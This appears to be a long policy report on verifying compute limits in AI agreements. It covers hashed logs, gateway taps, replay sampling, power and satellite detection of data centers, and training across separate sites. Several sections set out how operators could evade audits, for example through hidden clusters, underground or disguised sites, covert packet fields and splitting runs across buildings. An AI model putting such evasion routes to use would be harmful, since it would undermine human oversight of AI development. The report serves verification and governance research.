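The operator must not be able to rewrite the log after learning which part the auditor wants to see, and cryptographic hashes prevent this. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the string, and in practice nobody can reconstruct the file from the string or make a second file that matches it. The operator gives the auditor the hashes as the work proceeds and keeps the files. If the auditor later asks for a file, only the original will match the hash the auditor already has.

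A hash fixes a log but does not make it true, since the operator could have committed to a false one from the start. An auditor therefore needs evidence that the operator did not write. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose to get it from the cables that connect a cluster to the outside world. Their gateway device would work in four steps:

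1. The device intercepts all traffic into and out of the data center.
2. It evens out the timing and overwrites the free fields in the packet headers, where an operator could otherwise hide messages. Both sides contribute to the random numbers it uses for this, so neither controls them.
3. It hashes the contents and sends the auditor only the hashes. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of this signal, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
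4. The auditor later picks some of the hashes, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a protected facility, which replays the work.

A secret training run could still take place inside, but the operator could not send the resulting model out over the network without creating a hash that it would have to explain. The scheme depends on physical monitoring to ensure that no other cable leads out. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus fairly cheap parts. In April 2026 it existed only as a design. Taps on the links between chips would reveal more about the computation, but Baker and colleagues expect them to require redesigned hardware, because some of those links are packaged together with the chips.

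An honest replay can give a slightly different result from the original run because computers round off numbers, and chips working in parallel may add them in a different order each time. Engineers can force a fixed order. The AI company Thinking Machines reports that this slows its computation by about 5 percent, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports a minimal slowdown. Both use such software in real training runs, so this part of the method is fairly mature. Tests to distinguish a genuine training record from a fabricated one are less mature, and Baker and colleagues list them among the unsolved problems.

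Chips could also certify their work by signing a record of the code and data they used. This would give the most detailed view, but it depends on security features that researchers have repeatedly broken. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in such features from Intel and AMD. Manufacturers usually can't repair these flaws in finished chips, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

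### How many units an auditor has to replay

Replaying everything would take a second cluster as large as the first, but an auditor can learn a great deal from a small random sample. Suppose the log divides three months of work into a million units, and the operator has falsified a share *f* of them. The auditor replays *n* units chosen at random. Each choice has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on an honest unit, so:

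chance of finding at least one false unit = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of the units are false, an auditor has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one with 100 replays, 95 percent with 300 and 99 percent with about 460. The 300 replays would repeat only 0.03 percent of the cluster's work. If the operator falsifies only 0.1 percent of the units, the auditor needs about 3,000 replays for a 95 percent chance.

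The formula assumes that replaying a false unit always exposes it. If it does so only half the time, and 1 percent of units are false, the chance that 300 replays expose at least one falls from 95 to 78 percent.

The auditor must also draw the sample from everything the chips did, because a log whose entries are all accurate can still omit a night's work. Sampling by machine and time is therefore safer. The auditor names a rack of chips and a ten-minute period, and the operator has to account for what those chips did in that time.

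Even this sample covers only the declared site. A company could train one model in a declared cluster and an equally large one in a hidden cluster. Half of its computing would be undeclared, but if the company reports every unit in the declared cluster honestly, *f* is zero for the auditor. The chance of finding the hidden run, 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, is then zero for any *n*, even if the auditor replays all million units.

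### Operations unaccounted for

Sensors offer another check on unreported work at a declared site. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring the power and other physical traces of the chips, and comparing the work they could have done with the work in the log. The balance resembles the one that nuclear inspectors draw up:

operations unaccounted for = operations the chips could have done − operations in the declared work

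At a third of top speed, 100,000 H100-equivalents can do about 5.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the operator's log shows only 3.5 × 10^26, the missing 1.6 × 10^26 would be enough to train a model above the American threshold. But the chips may have been idle or running inefficient code. Power readings can settle whether they were idle, because busy chips draw much more power, but are less help in identifying inefficient code.

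At a large cluster, as at a large reprocessing plant, a small percentage error can hide a significant amount. A site with 760,000 H100-equivalents can do about 3.9 × 10^27 operations in the same 90 days. An error of 5 percent would be nearly 2 × 10^26 operations, about twice the American threshold. Baker and colleagues accept that such sensors are suitable only where a small undeclared share would not matter much. Engineers still lack reliable methods for predicting how much power a given workload should use.

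### Clusters that may run models but not train them

Some proposed agreements would forbid large training runs but let companies run finished models, which is called inference. Under such an agreement, an auditor might not have to understand every computation if the cluster's design made training impractical.

One approach is to limit bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between racks. This option appears in the *Summary* of a longer study of verification by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. Racks that train a model together have to exchange updates to its parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, a full update is a terabyte, which would take nearly 28 hours to leave a rack at 10 megabytes per second. Answering questions in text needs only a few megabytes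 per second by rough estimates, so ordinary users might notice little difference, but video needs far more. The limit is also less effective against methods designed for training over slow links, and nobody has tested it on a cluster of the largest size.

A rack could still gradually build a new model in its memory. To prevent this, an auditor could require regular wipes. The auditor sends the rack enough random data to fill its memory and asks for all of it back. A rack that returns all the data had no room for anything else, and the operator can then reload an approved model. In a first test by the engineering company Amodo Design, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped, enough to hold a hundred copies of a trillion-parameter model. The method as tested is much too slow for daily use, but keeping storage drives outside the racks might reduce the time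 to less than an hour.

Replay could also reveal training by the size of each unit of work. Daniel Reuter and colleagues proposed in 2026 that operators be required to reproduce every output from a fixed model, a small input and a small amount of computing. A prompt of a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) is about 2 megabytes. A training step on a very large model starts from 10 to 20 terabytes of parameters and intermediate values, millions of times more. The auditor could check these sizes without reading the operator's code. The idea is promising but too new for other researchers to have tested it thoroughly.

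Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without disclosing the information behind it, would reveal even less. An operator could prove that a certain output came from the model whose hash the auditor holds, while keeping the model's parameters secret. But in informal tests on very small models in 2026, a proof took more than a million times as long as the original computation.

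Proving only a sample of tokens would make the amount of computing more manageable. If the operator reserved 0.1 percent of its computing for proofs, it could prove about one token in a billion, and a cheating operator could expect to produce around a billion false tokens before a check caught one. Specialists object that each proof may also have to cover all the text before the token, which could multiply the computing needed by another 10,000, though this is disputed. Programming errors in some existing proof systems have also allowed people to prove false statements.

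### Signs of another cluster

An auditor who finds nothing wrong at a declared cluster may still find evidence of an undeclared one. In North Korea, the clue was residue in a shared plant. Two AI clusters can share chips, staff, money or models, any of which might provide a similar clue.

Chips are the easiest thing for an auditor to count. If a company's invoices show 110,000 chips and the auditor finds 100,000 in the racks, the other 10,000 may have failed, or the company may have sold them. If they are in a hidden cluster, they could do 10^26 operations in about six months. The auditor would see the discrepancy only if the company recorded all 110,000 chips in the same books, so several proposals call for registering chips at the factory. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking a data center against its building plans to look for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

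Staff may know about a site that their employer has not declared. Baker and colleagues describe a scheme in which employees could confidentially see part of what their company had reported and would meet the auditors regularly. Anyone who had worked at a cluster missing from the report could then point out the omission. Illinois's new whistleblower safeguards cover only employees responsible for the risk of serious safety incidents, which would probably exclude the electricians and technicians who build and maintain clusters. Those workers would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

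Accounts can also provide leads, such as rent for an undeclared building. Baker and colleagues would also question implausible explanations, such as an AI company's claim that it used $1 billion of computing for weather simulations. They consider financial checks a supplement because companies can forge documents.

The best clue to a hidden training site would probably be a model at a declared site with no training record. Serving a powerful model to many users takes a lot of chips, so a company might train it at a hidden site and serve it from a declared one. A network tap at the declared site would record about a terabyte arriving. The auditor could ask which cluster had trained the model and look for the run in that cluster's log. Illinois law may give an auditor grounds to ask, because its threshold counts the original training run as well as later changes to the model.

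The answer might be innocent, since anyone can download large models that other developers have published. It might also be hard to check. Inspectors can date plutonium by the americium that builds up in it, but a file of parameters contains no comparable record of when or where a company trained the model, or how many operations the training used. If the company runs the model only at the hidden site, an audit of the declared cluster won't find this kind of clue.

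### Whether such audits could be ready within years

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed optimistic case. It concludes that states could not verify rules on data-center computing today, but probably could after up to five years of serious effort. Its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic: developers can train large models across many sites with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, armies and intelligence services use AI for secret work, and treaties have to cover even those uses.

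Harack and colleagues describe two ways to audit a declared AI cluster. One uses security features already present in leading AI chips, and the other adds devices to the network that commit to all the traffic. Either way, the evidence would go to a neutral data center that the parties had built and inspected together, where software would test it without showing it to anyone. Harack and colleagues think engineers could develop the external devices in as little as several months, because the devices can use older and simpler chips than AI training requires. They acknowledge many open questions about the difficulty, cost and time of installing the devices everywhere.

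The main political objection is that a company would have to expose its most valuable work to a system that a rival state had helped to design. Naci Cankaya, the gateway proposal's lead author, estimates in separate work that physical isolation could limit secret leaks from a replay facility to a few kilobits per second. That would protect a model much better than the ideas behind it. At one kilobit per second, stealing a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years, but a new training technique might fit into a ten-kilobyte description, which would take 80 seconds.

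The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential testing with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using chips' security features to evaluate AI safety without exposing either side's data. That trial was cooperative, and a hostile government would try much harder to defeat the system. MIRI warns that indirect methods, such as judging a workload from its power use, are hard to make robust against a determined cheat. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around most of the technical checks until research advances substantially.

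The five-year estimate seems plausible for the network devices. Cankaya and colleagues produced a fairly detailed design within a year of the Oxford report, and much of it relies on existing technology. The neutral data center looks harder, since rival governments would have to agree that it is safe for both.

Neither part would find a second, undeclared cluster. Cankaya and colleagues put undeclared computing "fully outside" the scope of their work. Harack and colleagues would rely mainly on satellite imagery and intelligence operations to find undeclared sites, which a state can do without the other side's consent.

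## What satellites and power records show about AI data centers

Even a hidden cluster would need a building, cooling equipment and a large supply of electricity. How easily analysts could find these from outside depends on the size of the training run.

### The physical size of a training run

The three American state laws apply from 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a company wants to finish a run of that size in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, on chips that each deliver 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. That is a fifth of an H100's top speed in an 8-bit format, or about 40 percent of its top speed in a 16-bit one. The company needs:

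10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000 H100-equivalents

At 1.4 kW per chip, including cooling, the cluster draws:

32,000 × 1.4 kW ≈ 45 MW

An H100 itself uses 0.7 kW. The rest of the power goes to other equipment in the racks, cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group measures data centers, gives default factors for these extras that would raise the total to between 1.5 and 1.7 kW per H100. Newer chips do more work per watt, and the group's figures for Colossus 2, the largest site, work out to between 1.0 and 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent with the same cooling factors. A reasonable middle value is therefore 1.4 kW.

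| Training run | H100-equivalents needed for 90 days | Power with cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Grok 4 | 160,000 | 225 MW |
| 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, a year of fivefold growth after Grok 4 | 800,000 | 1,100 MW |

The last row is an extrapolation, but Grok 4 dates from 2025, so its figure is best treated as a minimum for current frontier runs. A gigawatt can power about a million American homes, so a run of this size would need as much power as a large city.

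Training runs near the legal thresholds are much harder to spot. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce AI agreements, cites an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 MW, and warns that this estimate is probably too low. A cluster for a 10^25 FLOP run would draw less than 10 MW. A company could also do a 10^26 FLOP run on a smaller cluster by spreading it over a year, which would take about 8,000 chips and 11 MW.

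### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from a company announcement, news story, social media post or someone else's database, and its analysts then look for the exact location. After the New York Times reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, they searched satellite images of Madison County, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about.

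Three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Large cooling units, which look like boxes with fans from above, sit on the roof or around the walls. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows beside the building, and there is an electrical substation nearby.

Local permits provide some details that satellite images don't show. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centers normally need an air-quality permit. The application lists the number and capacity of the generators, and may also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak power demand, though this is becoming less reliable at the largest sites.

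The measurement starts with the cooling units. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a model that estimates how much heat a unit removes, based on its type, its size and the number and width of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 MW.

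From the cooling capacity, the analysts work out the IT power, meaning the power available to the computing equipment alone. They then estimate the number of chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × allowance for other computing equipment)

A data center with 100 MW of IT power would support about 82,000 H100s, using the allowance of 1.74 that the group applies by default when it has no server data sheet. Analysts often do not know which chips are inside, so they infer the type from what the owner was buying a few months before the building opened.

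Epoch AI says the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice its estimate. In practice it has seen smaller errors, and it expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. Where Epoch had another figure to compare with, its model gave between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. But Epoch had adjusted the model using some of the same data, so this was not a fully independent test. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch once got an implausible 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because its analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

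These errors are acceptable for comparing the world's largest sites but too large for checking a declaration. If a company reports 40,000 chips in a building that holds 50,000, counting the cooling fans will not reveal the extra 10,000.

### Why so much computing is uncounted

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced the public database in November 2025, when it covered 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that by July 2026 it covered more than 60 sites and about 27 percent of capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page lists 86 sites and 44 percent for 16 September. The estimate for 3 December is 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. Coverage has clearly grown, but by that interval the database could still be missing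 between about a fifth and 70 percent of the world's capacity.

This missing share does not measure secret computing, because Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites and, with some exceptions, leaves out those that opened before 2024. Its coverage is mostly American, partly because many governments elsewhere do not put permits online. The group also acknowledges that many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. Some buildings are hard to measure even when analysts know about them. A standard Amazon data center, for example, has no obvious fans and can hold tens of thousands of chips.

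Shared buildings account for some of the rest. In colocation, several companies rent racks in the same building and share its power and cooling. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, puts colocation at over 90 percent of public data centers and roughly a fifth of the world's computing capacity. A tenant's cluster in such a building doesn't have its own roof, substation or permit.

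Hidden clusters could still exist among this ordinary computing. When the database opened, the 13 sites held about 2.5 million of the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. The other 12.5 million could have handled almost 400 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. To rule out one unreported run, an outsider would have had to account for nearly all of that capacity.

### Construction in Ajman and turbines in Memphis

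Satellite pictures are quite good for checking what companies say about sites they have announced. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a trained imagery analyst followed a 100 MW data center that Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in October 2024 that work had begun, and a picture from the day before the announcement shows disturbed ground and the outline of the site. On 21 April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete, but a picture taken 18 days earlier shows that even the foundations were unfinished. If the metal supports visible in later pictures are the steel structures, they were still only nearing completion in August.

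The earliest picture in the study, from May 2024, is more relevant to secret sites. It shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units near a power station. Khazna had not yet announced the project, and nothing in the picture identifies the site as a data center.

The study's other case is Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis. The local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, had published a satellite image marked with the capacity of two substations, 8 MW for one and a planned 150 MW for the other. A third substation, visible in later images, was about the same size as the larger one, which suggested another 150 MW. The utility's announcement matched this estimate. Counting cooling units gave a much wider range, from 200 to 500 MW for the whole site.

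Pictures also exposed a permit breach at Colossus. According to the study, the company had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a chartered aircraft in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints the company began removing the extra ones, and by October a satellite picture showed 12. Outside observation succeeded here, but it depended on people knowing where to send the aircraft and what the permit allowed.

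### Huawei's site at Horinger

China is a harder test because American researchers have fewer documents to work with. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, an Epoch AI study published in November, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia with three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern buildings have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they probably do not contain powerful AI chips. They counted four completed buildings with dense cooling in the other two zones and estimated 286 MW of IT power.

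Some of the satellite pictures contain signs that buildings were running. One shows what appears to be condensed water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, some fans have coloured ghost images, because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments and the blades move in between. Three of the four buildings appeared to be in use by August 2026.

Cottier and Bye estimated from these buildings and Huawei's chip sales that Horinger had 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. They put this at about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI now lists Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would reduce the share to between 5 and 6 percent.

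Part of the estimate relies on information that satellites can't provide. On its *Huawei Horinger* page, Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across the wider development zone. This reduces the 286 MW to about 217 MW for all four buildings, of which the three in operation account for 170 MW. If Huawei had filled every rack, the number of chips would be almost a third higher than estimated.

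At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per H100-equivalent, Horinger could complete 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, in about 36 days. The lowest figure in the study's interval gives 80 days and the highest about 20, so the site could have passed the threshold within three months in any of these cases. The pictures do not show whether it did, and Huawei's documents describe servers designed for both training and running large models.

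The site was also public knowledge. Construction began with an official ceremony in October 2023, and the local government announced a completion filing for the fourth building in September 2026. The study shows how well analysts can measure a known Chinese site, which is easier than finding one its builders have tried to conceal.

### What the electricity reveals

Utility records can be more precise than a count of cooling fans because they show actual electricity use. A 45 MW cluster running for 90 days consumes about 97 gigawatt-hours, which its electricity supplier would notice. But in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect rough energy measurements to reveal only large violations. A meter reading also does not distinguish training from inference, since both keep the same chips busy.

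Many companies are now building their own power stations, so utility records may show only part of the power a data center uses. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centers. Analysts can still detect these sites because gas turbines need air-quality permits in the United States and can be counted from above, as they were in Memphis.

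Heat can also help identify data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using infrared to look for buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature all day, because chips run and need cooling around the clock. The paper says satellites probably can't tell AI data centers from others. The northern zone at Horinger suggests this is too pessimistic where the cooling is visible, since AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power as average servers in the same space, and so need more cooling. Sharper infrared images may also help. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can record heat in detail as fine as 3.5 metres.

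Satellite images and power records do not show what a data center's chips are being used for. Epoch AI often does not know which company is using a site either, because contracts between AI developers and data center owners are often secret. For a treaty or law that limits training, these gaps matter more than the error in the estimated number of chips.

Small data centers are hard to distinguish from other buildings. The Federation of American Scientists study focuses on data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW, so a cluster for 10^26 FLOP would fall just below its range. At around 0.1 MW, a data center's power use resembles that of a large hospital, a hotel or a cold-storage warehouse, according to *How to Catch a GPU*.

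Analysts also don't know how often they would miss a disguised site, because most of the sites they have studied were already public. The title of 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* is misleading, because its main examples, Prometheus and Colossus 2, were well-publicised projects. The sites found by accident in Ohio are better evidence that a search can work, but they were undisguised and stood in a business park where analysts were already looking for data centers. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, it may be unfeasible to identify even very large data centers without first knowing their location.

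### Compared with a reactor and a reprocessing plant

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and a cluster that could do 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would give off about as much heat as the 40 MW CIRUS reactor. The cluster and the reactor both need substantial cooling, and an analyst can use the heat to calculate an upper limit on how much computing the cluster does or how much plutonium the reactor produces.

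A reactor's shape can be distinctive, like the dome visible in the 1966 picture of Trombay, but Syria later hid a reactor inside an ordinary-looking building. An owner could similarly hide a data center's fans, though the heat would still have to leave the building. Frequent fuel changes at CIRUS also gave American analysts a clue to the reactor's purpose, while nothing comparable on the outside of a data center indicates which model its chips are training.

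Heat and power lines would help an analyst less at the Trombay reprocessing plant than at a large AI data center, because chemical separation does not need as much power. Reprocessing does release krypton, which few other activities do. A data center's generators may release exhaust, but that shows only that the site is making electricity.

Reprocessing plants are also rare, so the discovery of an unreported one is cause for serious concern. Most newly discovered data centers are harmless. If analysts screened 1,325 large data centers for forbidden training and wrongly suspected 5 percent of them, they would have about 66 innocent sites to investigate and might not have found a single guilty one.

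### Whether national intelligence could fill the gap

Governments can collect much of this evidence without the consent of the country they are watching. Wasil and colleagues list five methods: satellites and aircraft, informants, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. They expect each method to miss things that another would catch. For example, a bank transfer might point to a region where imports of cooling equipment have risen, and a satellite could then photograph the new buildings there.

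*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, makes a strong case that the largest AI data centers can be detected. Hundreds of thousands of chips need as much electricity as a small city, and the power lines for comparable factories are visible even in free satellite pictures. According to the paper, it is unlikely that any large data center now runs on buried lines.

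Slow construction also makes data centers easier to detect. At Horinger, 20 months passed between clearing the land and the start of the first AI building. A government that photographed likely areas every few months would have had several chances to notice the work before any training began.

Most objections concern an owner who expects to be watched. Wasil and colleagues suggest that such an owner could put the data center underground, pump its heat into a large body of water, or build it at a power station, where heavy electrical equipment would look normal. Baker and colleagues doubt that satellites and public sources would find underwater sites or others kept highly secret. Power monitoring needs the utility's help, which a hostile government could forbid. The owner could also hide the data center in an existing factory. According to the draft treaty, inspectors might have to visit every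 aluminium smelter to check that none had become a data center.

Governments may also fail to use or share what they collect. Before India's test, American agencies did not examine satellite pictures they had, apparently of the test area. The United States did not tell the IAEA about Syria's reactor until months after Israel had bombed it. An international auditor who relied on intelligence agencies would learn only what they chose to reveal, when they chose to reveal it, and might be unable to check it.

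National intelligence therefore looks fairly dependable for finding a new site of several hundred megawatts, the size a current frontier run would need if it took place in one building complex. It is much less dependable at 45 MW and probably poor at 4.5 MW, unless an informant or a shipment of chips points to the building. The owner of a 45 MW cluster could try to avoid detection by dividing it among ten ordinary-looking 4.5 MW buildings, if the chips could still train one model together over the distances between them.

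## Experiments in training across separate sites

Chips in separate buildings can train one model together only if they can do useful work between exchanges of data. Ordinary training leaves almost no time for that, because the chips have to combine their results at every step. Since 2023, researchers have found ways to combine results much less often, and volunteers have used these methods to train models over the internet.

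### Why ordinary training ties chips to one place

A large model does not fit on one chip. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, counts 16 bytes of memory per parameter during training, because the chips also store the gradients (the adjustments computed from the latest batch of data) and other working figures. A model with 535 billion parameters therefore takes up about 8.6 terabytes. Nvidia's B200 chip has about 0.2 terabytes of memory, so one copy of the model needs at least 44 chips.

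Operators speed up training by running many copies of a model at once, each on different data. After every step, the chips average the gradients from all the copies and make the same adjustment to each, so the copies stay identical. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) write in *Agora* that this requires links carrying hundreds of gigabytes a second between chips in one server and tens of gigabytes a second between servers, with delays of a few microseconds. They wanted to use internet connections instead, which are about a thousand times slower than the links between servers and have delays of tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

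Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long training would take if developers switched to home internet connections and changed nothing else. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, one exchange for a model of 671 billion parameters would take about eight days. Training needs some 235,000 exchanges, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

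### Low-communication training, step by step

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the method on which most later work builds. It goes in rounds:

1. Every group of chips starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each group trains its copy on its own data for many steps without contacting the others.
3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference is its update, which later versions of the method compress heavily.
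4. The groups exchange updates, average them and apply the average to the model they all started from. The result is the shared model for the next round.

In symbols, with α as a step size:

new shared model = old shared model − α × average of (old shared model − each group's model)

If α is 1 and there is no compression, the new model is the average of the groups' models. DiLoCo also carries over some of the direction of earlier rounds. Douillard and colleagues found that DiLoCo with eight groups performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. Epoch AI interprets the results as showing a small loss of quality.

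Later methods mostly shrink the update or reduce the time training spends waiting for it. *Streaming DiLoCo* (2025), for example, sends different parts of the model at different times while training continues, and uses 4 bits per number instead of 32. Other methods send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later round.

The copies drift apart between exchanges, and the damage grows with the number of groups. Epoch AI calculates from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that going from one group to eight costs as much quality as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, then:

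extra computing needed for *n* groups ≈ 1.5^(log₈ *n*)

This gives a factor of about 1.6 for ten groups and 6 for 10,000. The figure for 10,000 groups is far outside what researchers have tested, and newer methods may do better. In *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026), each group swaps small parts of its model directly with some of the others, and has more partners as the number of groups grows. Quality fell less than when groups swapped whole models.

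### The largest public runs

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) call Covenant-72B the largest run of its kind, and it appears to have remained so through 2026. The table compares it with three other training runs over the internet. The computing totals use the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token of training text, except for Pluralis-8B, whose developers measured the total. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

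| Run | Parameters | Participants at one time | Total FLOP | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 14 groups of 8 chips | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% on MMLU |
| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | Approved groups | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Up to 20 groups, usually of 8 chips | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% on MMLU |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | About 100 machines | 3.1 × 10^22 | Close to an ordinary run in training error |

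Anyone with at least eight B200 chips could join the Covenant-72B training run, and software scored each contribution before accepting it. Each round was capped at 20 groups and averaged 16.9. Lidin and colleagues count participants rather than sites, so some groups may have shared a site.

Each group trained for 30 steps, or 20 minutes, between exchanges. The software then divided the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each, with 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position. The reported compression of more than 146-fold follows from these settings:

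(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146

Compression cut each update from 288 GB to about 2 GB, and the groups exchanged updates only once every 30 steps. As a result, they sent about 4,400 times less data than in ordinary training.

The paper's bandwidth figures seem inconsistent. It gives limits of 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads, and an average exchange time of 70 seconds, which would keep the chips busy 94.5 percent of the time. But at 500 megabits a second, a group would need about ten minutes to download 19 other updates of 2 GB each, leaving its chips idle for at least a third of the time. The 70 seconds would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes a second, which would make them eight times higher. Training Covenant-72B may therefore have needed faster connections than the paper suggests.

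Covenant-72B scored slightly higher on MMLU than two models of similar size trained in ordinary clusters, LLM360's K2 (65.5 percent) and Meta's Llama 2 70B (65.6 percent). It scored lower than both on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. These scores can't isolate the effect of training over the internet, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the three teams used different training data. They do show that the method can produce a working model at this scale, which was not obvious after Consilience scored no better than chance.

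*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison, in which a small model trained across three supercomputers performed worse than the same model trained in one place. After 20,000 steps, the distributed model's perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, where lower is better) was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for the single-site model. Communication overhead was only 6 percent when the sites exchanged data every 1,000 steps. The paper calls the value of such training "operational rather than competitive", since it lets researchers combine separate allocations of computer time.

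To train Pluralis-8B, the company Pluralis Research divided the model into seven stages. Each machine held only one stage, so no participant needed room for a whole copy. Machines passed compressed results from stage to stage, and those holding the same stage averaged a random 5 percent of their parameters every 20 steps. Over 40 days, 330 contributors' machines took part, with no more than about 60 running at a time. Most used consumer graphics cards. Pluralis ran another 44 machines itself, including all those for the first and last stages. The run processed 63 percent as much text per unit of computing power as an ordinary H100 cluster would have.

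Some kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, are easier to spread across sites. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that scored well. Making the attempts takes much of the computing, and machines can do it separately, using a slightly outdated copy of the model. More than 800 machines did this for INTELLECT-2, a training run on a model with 32 billion parameters, and they used four times as much computing as the machines that updated the model. Training this way also makes it harder to distinguish clusters that train models from clusters that only run them.

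### The distance to the frontier

Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. An ordinary run by a small team can also be larger than Covenant-72B. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes an open project with ten staff that planned to train a model on 18 trillion tokens in about three months. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token, so the run would take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

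In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and, by Epoch AI's estimate, close in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted that the trend would last that long, because volunteers would have to find the chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak. A network with hardware worth as much as Bitcoin's could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

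The past year supports the doubt that training runs over the internet will keep growing twentyfold a year. Epoch AI estimated that the largest had used up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so another year at that rate would have produced a run of about 10^25 FLOP. No public run near that size seems to have appeared, while frontier runs have probably kept growing. But one year is a short time, and a single well-funded project could restore the trend.

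Volunteers training models over the internet could cross a fixed legal threshold long before they reach the frontier. The European threshold is 21 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B, and the American threshold is 210 times. If internet runs grew twentyfold a year, they would pass the European threshold in about a year and the American one in less than two.

### Large companies with several sites

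Large AI companies are not short of chips, as volunteers are, but they have other reasons to train across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats this as a separate development from volunteer training. One reason to use several sites is the supply of electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* suggests that companies could build smaller data centers near power plants with a few hundred megawatts to spare and use the data centers as a single cluster.

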